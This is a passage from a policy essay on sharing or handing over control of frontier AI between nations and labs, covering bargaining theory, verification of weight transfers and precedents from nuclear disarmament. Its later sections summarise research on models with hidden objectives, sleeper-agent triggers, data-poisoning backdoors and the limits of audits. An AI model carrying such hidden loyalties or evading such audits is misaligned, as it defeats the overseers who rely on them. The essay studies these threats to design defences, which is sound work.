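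The United States relaxed its conditions once it needed Russia. In 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the International Space Station unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, and in 2005 Congress made an exception so that NASA could keep buying seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. From the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, Soyuz was the only way for astronauts to reach the station. NASA's inspector general put the cost of 70 seats between 2006 and 2020 at about $3.9 billion. A coalition that admits a rival on conditions should therefore avoid relying on that rival for anything it can't replace.

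In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with the Chinese government without special permission. Ten years later China put the first part of its own space station into orbit. China had planned a station since 1992, so its exclusion wasn't the only reason it built one, but the ban didn't stop it.

The case for admitting Russia to the International Space Station was unusually easy to make. Russia was poor and no longer competing for the lead in space, and each country could build its own module without showing the others how. China is competing for the lead in AI, and a jointly trained model can't be divided into parts that each country builds separately.

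### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York on 20 September. After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It wasn't clear how serious an incident had to be to justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who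 would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This exchange could matter more than the warning channel, because a warning comes after something has gone wrong.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. The first version could require a person to approve every target, while the second might only require a general to approve a whole campaign.

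So far the agreement rests on Bessent's description of a conversation. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would go further, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

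The chip restrictions are far more precise. The Commerce Department released them on 16 November, and they took effect on the 19th, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They mainly target Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

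The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} = 750{,}000 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

or about 750 H100 chips, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they would take about 39 days to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP at which the draft treaty would ban training. They would need more than a century to reach MacAskill's $10^{27}$. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough unlicensed computing power for modest models but not for frontier ones.

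Compared with *Chips for Peace*, the rule imposes restrictions but offers hardly any rewards. Whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its parent company has its headquarters, not on how safely it trains its models. Officials will judge applications case by case, so they could reward good behaviour, but the main provisions don't commit them to it. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which a coalition might want as members. American companies that file reports are exempt from this requirement.

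The rule and the dialogue come from the same part of the government. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the restrictions, and Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks. China threatened countermeasures that week, but its account of the Shenzhen meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Both governments seem willing to discuss accidents while they disagree over chips.

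UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It was not publicly clear afterwards whether the meeting had taken place or produced anything.

### Other proposals, and the distance to shared control

China has its own plans for a global body. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. The organization's stated aims were to help countries cooperate, bring AI to poorer ones and coordinate rules. China would be a founder and perhaps the most influential member, so it wouldn't have to accept terms that Washington had already written. But the proposal did not offer other countries a say over the models that Chinese labs build.

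Britain wants to bring the United States and China into an AI safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, would need both countries' approval, and few people know what form the pact would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

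None of this amounts to shared control. Neither country has transferred weights, chips or legal title to the other, or gained a vote or veto over the other's training runs or releases. The exchange on testing comes closest, but each government would still decide for itself what to do with the results.

Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) suggests that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common minimum requirements would be a realistic step, since each government could enforce them on its own labs without sharing secrets. The two governments would begin to share control only when one had to delay a release because the other objected to the test results.

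## Will a leader give up control?

The United States and China have so far talked about AI without giving up any control over their own labs. Most plans for a handoff would require the leading state or lab to share part of what puts it ahead. The leader might refuse even a deal that would leave everyone better off, because its partners could break the deal once they had the technology. This is known as a commitment problem.

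Fearon described the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) while trying to explain why states fight. War is wasteful, so both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting. Rational states might still fail to settle because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal, even if they know everything about each other.

Fearon compares the second case to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

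The problem also arises when one state is about to become stronger. The rising state would promise restraint to avoid an attack now, but both sides know that it will be able to demand more later. The declining state may therefore attack, even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept". This can happen without either side being unusually greedy or mistaken.

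A leader considering a handoff is in a similar position to the declining state, since the transfer would strengthen its partners. But the leader can avoid this by keeping the technology, without starting a war.

### Powell's condition

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large, rapid shift in power is the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem. These problems can make peaceful deals fail even when both sides have full information.

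In his model, two players divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Each values a benefit in the next period at $\delta$ times the same benefit now, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream is worth $B = 1/(1-\delta)$. By acting alone at time $t$, player 1 could secure a total of $M_1(t)$ over that period and all later ones, and player 2 could secure $M_2(t)$. Acting alone destroys some of the benefit.

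Let player 2 be the leader and player 1 the partners, who will be stronger in the next period. The partners can give the leader all of this period's benefit. After that, they can't credibly promise to accept less than $M_1(t+1)$, because they could get that much by breaking the deal. The leader therefore refuses if

$$M_2(t) > 1 + \delta\,[B - M_1(t+1)]$$

which Powell rearranges into

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

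The left side measures how much power shifts to the partners in one period, and the right side measures how much both players together gain by cooperating. The deal fails when the shift is larger than the gain.

The condition can hold without a war. Powell applies the mechanism to coups and to politicians who protect a policy from their successors. In the second case, the difficulty may be that one Congress can't bind another.

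### A worked case

Suppose a joint project is worth 1, where all values are yearly averages. Keeping control is worth 0.7 to the leader, which is 0.8 minus 0.1 for the risk of racing. The partners get 0.2 if the leader goes alone. They offer the leader 0.75 and would keep 0.25, so each side would be 0.05 better off.

After the transfer, the leader could secure only 0.3 by leaving, while the partners could secure 0.6 without it. The partners can therefore reopen the deal and offer, say, 0.35, which the leader would have to accept because leaving would be worse. The leader foresees this and refuses the original offer, even though 0.75 is more than 0.7.

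Paying the leader in advance doesn't help enough. If $\delta = 0.9$, the first year makes up a tenth of the total value. The partners could let the leader have everything that year, but afterwards they would leave it at most 0.4, since they could get 0.6 alone. The leader's average would be

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

In Powell's condition, with everything on the same scale, the shift in power is $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.34$ and the gain from cooperation is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

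### The partners' fear

The partners, for their part, worry that the leader will keep a copy of the weights, take their money and chips, and continue alone. If their help had raised the value of going alone from 0.7 to 0.8, the leader would be the one to reopen the deal, because it had agreed to only 0.75. Partners who expect this will hold back their contributions.

Reassuring both the leader and its partners is difficult. If the leader deletes every copy, it loses its main protection against its partners. Better checks for hidden copies would reassure the partners but could make the leader less willing to sign unless it had other protection.

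Aschenbrenner's plan reverses the roles, because China would have to trust a United States that had already won the race.

### Instalments

The leader could hand over control in stages rather than all at once, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed for atomic energy.

Some theory supports this. Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that also provides military strength. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, but the weakening state never fights if each concession changes the balance only slightly, because another period of peace is worth as much to it as fighting now. War becomes possible when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in strength. If war destroys a fraction $d$ of the benefits, Powell finds that a jump of at least $d/(1-d)$ in one side's chance of winning is needed to ensure a war. For $d = 0.1$,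 that is about 11 percentage points.

But small steps take time. In the worked case, suppose the partners gain strength gradually and let the leader have all the benefits during the transfer. Afterwards they leave it 0.4. The leader does better than going alone only if the transfer takes at least seven years:

$$(1 - 0.9^7) \times 1 + 0.9^7 \times 0.4 \approx 0.71$$

A six-year transfer would give the leader 0.68. The partners would average about 0.29, more than the 0.2 they would get if the leader went alone. But they would receive nothing for seven years, which is far longer than the American lead over Chinese labs.

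Weights are also hard to transfer gradually. A partner may be unable to use half of a file, but it can run the whole model once the rest arrives. Other parts of control are easier to hand over in stages. A leader could first share test results, then give its partners a veto over releases, and transfer the weights last.

The last instalment is the hardest to hand over, because afterwards the leader can no longer punish a partner that cheats by withholding the rest. If the partners expect the leader to keep the last instalment for this reason, they have less reason to behave well before the second-to-last. The same problem can then spread to the earlier instalments until the whole plan fails.

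The leader could make the last instalment small. It could also keep supplying something its partners need, such as new models, but then some control would never move. Fearon suggests another possibility from older European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Partners with a strong chip industry could similarly give the leader equipment as it gave them weights, so that leaving would be worth more than 0.3.

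### Votes and divided keys

Guaranteed votes, like those the United States had in Intelsat, could make it harder for the partners to reopen the deal by themselves. If the leader could block any change to its share, they would have to break the treaty openly. This may deter them, but only if they would lose more by breaking it than they would gain, which in the worked case is up to 0.45 from pushing the leader from 0.75 down to 0.3. The votes don't change what the leader could secure after leaving.

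Joint custody does change what each side can do alone. The project encrypts the weights and divides the key so that it can be used only if several parties agree. In one standard method, the key is one of six unknown numbers in the formula for a curve, and each of nine countries gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five reveal nothing about the key.

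Forethought's 2026 design lets any six of the nine founders unlock the model's weights. This protects the partners, because the United States cannot unlock the weights alone, but it does little to reassure the United States, because six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it. A better arrangement for both sides would split the key into two halves and require both to run the model. The United States would hold one half, and the other would be divided so that any five of the remaining founders could reconstruct it.

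Suppose this meant each side could secure only 0.2 by leaving. The partners' promise of 0.75 would become credible, since they would do better by keeping 0.25 than by leaving. Either side could still threaten to block the project to get better terms, so it should be easier to stop a dangerous model than to start one. The kill switches in MacAskill's design would serve this purpose.

Joint custody has technical limits too. The computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the hardware must prevent anyone from copying them at that point. Partners who have learned the training methods could also build a new model, which the old key wouldn't control.

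### Ukraine's warheads and outside guarantors

An outside guarantor is the equivalent of Fearon's sheriff. With one in place, the assumption that the partners can reopen the deal without punishment no longer holds. But the guarantor has to be strong enough to impose a penalty, and willing to do so years later, when it may have other priorities.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world, remained in Ukraine. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States promised aid. In Budapest that December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in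 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

The exchange of warheads for fuel worked fairly well because both sides could deliver in stages. Under the first ten-month schedule, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. But Russia had to keep its promise about borders after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

The Budapest Memorandum was also weak as a guarantee. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The signatories agreed to consult if questions arose, and to seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. In March 2014 President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state to which Russia had made no binding promises.

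People still dispute how much control Ukraine gave up. Moscow held the launch codes. A 1991 agreement required Russia's president to get Ukraine's consent for a launch, but Ukraine had no technical way to enforce this. Those who think Ukraine never had operational control conclude that it gave up a bargaining chip rather than a working deterrent.

Others point out that Ukraine had a major missile factory, engineers who built guidance systems, and custody of the warheads. It might have gained control of some of the weapons within a year or two, though it would have struggled to maintain the warheads and would have faced sanctions or worse. Ukraine probably gave up a real option, but the option was worth much less than the size of the arsenal suggests.

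This makes Ukraine a poor match for a leader giving up frontier AI that it fully controls, but better evidence about what protects a party after a transfer. The Budapest promise lasted almost twenty years, then failed when a signatory with the power to break it did so and the other signatories were not prepared to fight over it.

### The labs' promises and domestic law

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter said OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

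OpenAI's April 2026 principles no longer include this promise, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). The company instead expects that it will sometimes need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before continuing its work, Mint's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* reports. This is a much weaker commitment. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it isn't clear whether the company considers the old promise binding.

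OpenAI's promise to step aside would be hard to enforce, because the company could decide for itself whether a competitor was safe enough or close enough. The promise also applied only when another project was ahead, so keeping it would be little evidence that a leader would give up its lead.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed this pledge in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes some sense, since a lab that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the old promise would have mattered most when competition was close, because that is when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

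Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks in November. According to WPXI, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay shows that a lab can hold back without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose how long to wait, and a six-week delay is much easier to accept than giving up control.

Domestic law can make such promises harder to break because it can penalize the party that breaks them. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. One requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI can't drop this requirement as easily as a line in its charter, because it made the agreement with state officials.

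Law could also protect a lab that hands control to its own government, since the owners could sue for compensation. A foreign government could rely less on American law, because no court has the power to enforce a deal between the two countries.

### When going alone is dangerous

Leaders sometimes share, and Powell's condition helps explain when. In the worked case, the leader lost only 0.1 by racing. If it lost at least 0.34, going alone would be worth 0.46 or less. The leader could then accept the deal without any of the remedies, if its partners gave it everything in the first year and 0.4 afterwards.

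Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that radical cooperation becomes more feasible when a technology threatens everyone's survival, because failure would be terrible for all sides and their long-term interests are more closely aligned. The shared threat only helps if the leader believes the technology is dangerous in its own hands. A government that mainly fears its rivals' AI may race faster.

Rivals can also make it dangerous for a leader to keep sole control. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument, claims that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Its rivals would see the leader as a rising power whose promises they can't trust. Fearon notes that such a state may have a reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. The leader might therefore share control even with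 partners it didn't fully trust.

Cost is another reason to share. Forethought estimates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Partners could pay part of this and promise the leader first access to advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, supply China, or stop their citizens from working on American projects. MacAskill thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because his project requires fairly little of the United States.

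Officials' reasons for sharing also depend on how powerful they expect AI to become. If they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, MacAskill expects cost to matter more. If they expect an intelligence explosion, he thinks they would accept much larger costs and other countries would make more serious threats. An international project is more likely in the second case, but he thinks officials are more likely to take the first view. Expecting an intelligence explosion might also make officials value winning more, which could cancel out some of the extra pressure to share.

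## Can a transfer be verified?

No inspector can assure worried partners that a leader hasn't kept a copy of its weights. But inspectors can limit what anyone does with a hidden copy, and that may be enough for some agreements.

Suppose Corvus, the invented lab, agrees to hand its best model to an international project. The project will want to know whether the weights, code and chips on the list arrived, and whether Corvus kept anything back. Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction between correctness and completeness. If a country declares 100 kilograms of uranium and its store contains 100 kilograms, the declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the country has another 20 kilograms elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also separate completeness from authenticity when one state gives knowledge to another. The knowledge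 is authentic if it is true as far as the sender knows and came from an agreed process.

Even a correct and complete delivery could include a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Finding such a loyalty takes a different kind of audit from checking that the delivery is correct and complete.

### Checking what arrived

The easiest check is to compare the cryptographic hash of the file the project received with the hash Corvus declared. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single weight would almost certainly change it. The project can also count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and test whether the model performs as well as Corvus said.

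A matching hash only shows that Corvus delivered the file it declared, which might be its second-best model. To check that the file came from the training run Corvus describes, the project can repeat parts of the run. Labs save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector can pick some intervals at random, start from the saved copy, repeat the training with the recorded data and code, and see whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. If a fraction $f$ of the intervals is false and the inspector repeats $k$ of them, the chance of missing every false one is about

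$$(1-f)^k$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $k = 60$, that is 4.6%. If the run had 10,000 intervals, the check would use only 0.6% of the original computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include partial repetition among their methods, but say researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to evade it.

Unpublished methods are harder to check than files. The project could try to reproduce Corvus's results, question Corvus's researchers, or compare their answers with what the project members' intelligence services know. Harack and colleagues think questioning staff works when little is at stake, but is very hard to make credible in a secretive setting.

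### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer it in less than 14 minutes. To prove that Corvus has no copy, inspectors would have to search every drive its staff could have reached, including drives nobody has told them about. Corvus can delete its known copies in front of witnesses, but this doesn't prove that no others exist. It is still worth doing, because anyone who keeps a copy afterwards has clearly broken the agreement.

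Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can only offer evidence that it lacks one.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it had bomb drawings and instructions from Pakistan, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023). Inspectors could examine Libya's set but couldn't establish who else had one. Swiss investigators later found bomb designs on computers belonging to members of the smuggling network that had supplied Libya.

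Verification has better prospects for a model that hasn't been trained yet. If the chips encrypted its weights from the start of training, and only other monitored chips could decrypt them, a hidden copy would be useless without those chips. Baker and colleagues mention this as a possible use of security features in chips. The chips would have to resist tampering by their owner, and the method couldn't help with models that labs have already trained on ordinary machines.

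### What someone could do with a hidden copy

Using a copy takes chips, and improving it takes many more. Suppose a frontier training run needs $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. Finishing in 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds, would take

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 145{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

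With their servers and cooling, these chips might draw about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. The buildings, power lines and purchases would be hard to hide.

Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a terabyte of weights, and 16 leave some room for the calculations. A single server with eight of the newer H200 chips could just about run it.

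| Use of a hidden copy or hidden chips | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 16 | None |
| Train the copy further, with 1% of the original operations | 1,000 | About 145 days |
| Train a comparable model from the beginning | 10,000 | About 4 years |
| Train a comparable model from the beginning | 145,000 | 100 days |

Suppose a country has a million such chips and inspectors can account for the use of 99% of them. The other 10,000 could run more than 600 copies of the model, but would need four years to train a comparable one. Inspection can therefore restrict how much work a copy does and how quickly anyone improves it, even though it can't rule out that a copy exists.

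The copy also loses value as better models appear. If Amodei is right about how short the American lead is, a copy that an American lab secretly kept for a year would probably be no better than what Chinese labs could build by then.

This is much less reassuring if the agreement stops the development of better models. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a hidden copy of the last frontier model could remain among the best in the world for decades, and someone could run a trillion-parameter copy without exceeding the treaty's 16-chip threshold for supervision.

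Better training methods also weaken the limit. If they cut the operations needed tenfold, 10,000 hidden chips could train a comparable model in about 145 days instead of four years. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such progress may be rapid, and that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Some harmful uses need only one copy of a model. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after a better one exists, although better models might help with defence.

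### Methods of verification and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that owners accurately describe their declared uses of chips and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six "layers" of verification that rely on chips, external devices or people. These would complement a registry of each chip's owner and location, and visits to the data centres listed there.

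| Method | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and data-centre inspection | Compare chips on site with sales and ownership records | Secret production and chips that were never registered | Could start with existing records and ordinary inspectors |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing | Some features exist, but major problems remain |
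| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Compare a data centre's physical activity with its declared work | Small uses disappear in the margin of error | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Nearly ready |
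| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | People may lie successfully | Available |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | In use |

If the six layers from chip features to intelligence were independent and each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a cheat would escape all of them 1.6% of the time. A copy of the model on a few unregistered chips would be much more likely to escape, because chip features, taps and meters can't monitor machines that don't have them. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. They point out that a cheat will exploit the part of the system least likely to catch him.

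A violation is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If five people know about a hidden copy, the chance that at least one reports it is 23%. If a hundred people know about a secret training run, it is 99.4%. These chances would be lower at a lab with very loyal staff, and might be lower still if a government threatened the staff's families.

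Workload checks create another problem, because a lab would have to show inspectors the models and data it wants to protect. Harack and colleagues propose that the lab publish hashes of its encrypted records as its data centre works, which would not reveal the contents. Later, the lab would send the records to a neutral data centre whose hardware and software both sides have inspected. Machines there would confirm that the records match the published hashes, run tests that the inspectors keep secret from the lab, and then delete the records. They would release only the test results, so the inspectors would never see the lab's model.

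No one could yet rely on this arrangement for an agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have not been built or have not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to cheat such a system. In April 2026, Harack was still making the general case for new tools in *AI Verification*.

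A handoff in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mainly on chip counts, site visits, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. A government that expects to share control later should start work on the other verification methods well before negotiations begin. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests giving a US national project its own verification team, which would work with other countries on common standards.

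### South Africa's missing history

South Africa is the closest precedent for checking after the fact that a declaration is complete. In September 1991 it signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declared its nuclear facilities and material. It had long been suspected of building bombs, so the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete.

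*South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*, the IAEA's report of September 1992, describes how inspectors examined the records of two enrichment plants. Some records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years. The inspectors compared reported production with electricity use, took samples and visited abandoned buildings. They also calculated whether the uranium-235 entering each plant matched the amount leaving it in enriched and depleted uranium.

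The uranium total didn't match at either South African plant. The explanation may have been innocent. Officials had measured depleted uranium carelessly because it was worth little, but it made up a large part of the total. The other records agreed with each other, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before signing the agreement. Kelley, who took part in the later inspections, counts seven devices. The declaration hadn't mentioned them and didn't have to, because the treaty covered the material South Africa had when it joined. By then, the government had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the declared stock. A fairly accurate inventory of uranium could therefore omit the most important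 fact about the programme, which was that it had produced weapons.

The inspectors had even visited Vastrap, the site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had drilled shafts for nuclear tests. When they asked to see it in 1992, officials showed them a metal shed and said the air force used it as a store and workshop. The inspectors found no evidence of a nuclear test, and none had taken place.

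After de Klerk's announcement, South Africa gave the IAEA much more help. By September 1993 the agency could conclude that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced. The agency took far longer to reach a conclusion about the country as a whole. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's statement for 2010, nineteen years after the original declaration, was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

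Inspectors could try a similar calculation for AI, with chip-hours in place of uranium. They could estimate how many operations a lab's chips performed from how long they ran, then subtract the operations the lab says it used for training and for serving customers. A large difference might reveal an undeclared model. It wouldn't reveal an extra copy of a declared one, because a model, unlike uranium, can be duplicated, and copying it uses almost no computing.

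The South African case also shows how much verification depends on old records. Kelley says the country had destroyed most of its weapons records before inspectors arrived, and his first recommendation is to preserve evidence until someone has analysed it. A lab could make the same mistake by deleting its training logs and saved models for security. It would be better to lock them in joint custody until the audit is over.

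Inspectors need clear authority as well as records. Governments and lawyers have disagreed about whether the IAEA's standard agreement lets it check that a state has declared everything. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) argues that the agency began interpreting the agreement this way only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI treaty should state plainly that inspectors may look for undeclared models and chips, and specify how they can get into undeclared sites. Kelley notes that the IAEA has the right to demand special inspections but has almost never used it, and he thinks it has lost that right in practice.

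Even good evidence of completeness may not persuade a government that has decided otherwise. By 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, according to Kelley, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

### Auditing a delivered model for secret loyalties

The United States once considered giving Pakistan technology to protect its nuclear weapons from unauthorised use. Pakistani officials worried that it might also let Washington stop Pakistan from using them, and Harack and colleagues say that no available method could show whether it would. A government that receives another country's AI model has the same worry. The model might work well for years, then give bad advice in a crisis or follow a secret instruction from the people who trained it.

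Researchers have tested audits by training models with hidden objectives and asking other people to find those objectives. In an experiment published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated scoring used during training, and to conceal this. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but a fourth team that could only send the model prompts did not. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI system working alone found the same objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another system combined the findings of many investigations.

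These results suggest that a recipient should insist on the training records as well as the weights. But the human test used only one model, too few for a reliable detection rate, and included no clean models to show how often auditors raise false alarms. AuditBench, a set of 56 test models from early 2026, is broader and includes models with secret geopolitical loyalties. The investigators' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and extra training against confessing made the audits harder.

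False alarms matter because most delivered models will presumably be clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of models have a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 75% of them but also flags 5% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is disloyal is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.75}{0.02 \times 0.75 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 23\%$$

A recipient that accused the supplier after every alarm would be wrong about three-quarters of the time. If the model passed the test, the chance that it had a hidden loyalty would fall from 2% to about 0.5%. That is a useful reduction, though perhaps too small for a model that will help command an army.

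Some detection results look much better. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. They found that a simple measurement of a model's internal activity could distinguish triggered from normal behaviour, ranking a random triggered case above a random normal one more than 99% of the time. But the measurement works only while the model is responding to the trigger. An auditor who never guesses the trigger would detect nothing, so the method is more useful for monitoring a model after delivery. The researchers also warned that the result might depend on how they had made their test models.

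Training records can help, but a small amount of bad data is easy to miss. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was about 0.00016% of the training data. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, and a sophisticated loyalty might need more examples. Still, random checks of training would probably miss so few documents. If they all fell within one of 10,000 training intervals, rerunning 60 intervals chosen at random would have only a 0.6% chance of including it. An auditor would need to search all the data, possibly with help from AI, and confirm that the supplier had handed all of it over, which is again the problem of completeness.

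There may also be a mathematical limit to what an audit can detect. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain simple models can contain a planted backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to the full model and its training data. The result doesn't cover today's large language models, but it is a reason not to treat a clean audit as proof that a model has no backdoor.

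Recipients could depend less on audits if they took part in the model's development. If their own engineers helped to choose the data and watched the training, an insider who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would have to hide it from several governments. For a model that already exists, recipients could limit what it may do alone and have independently trained models check its work. These checks would offer less protection if the same supplier had trained all the models.

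## Loss, theft and seizure during a handover

A model is easiest to steal, seize or lose control of while it is moving between holders. For a time, the old and new holders both have copies, and both staffs can access them. If something goes wrong, people may not know whose orders to follow. A rival that wants the weights also has a reason to act before they are moved to a better-guarded building.

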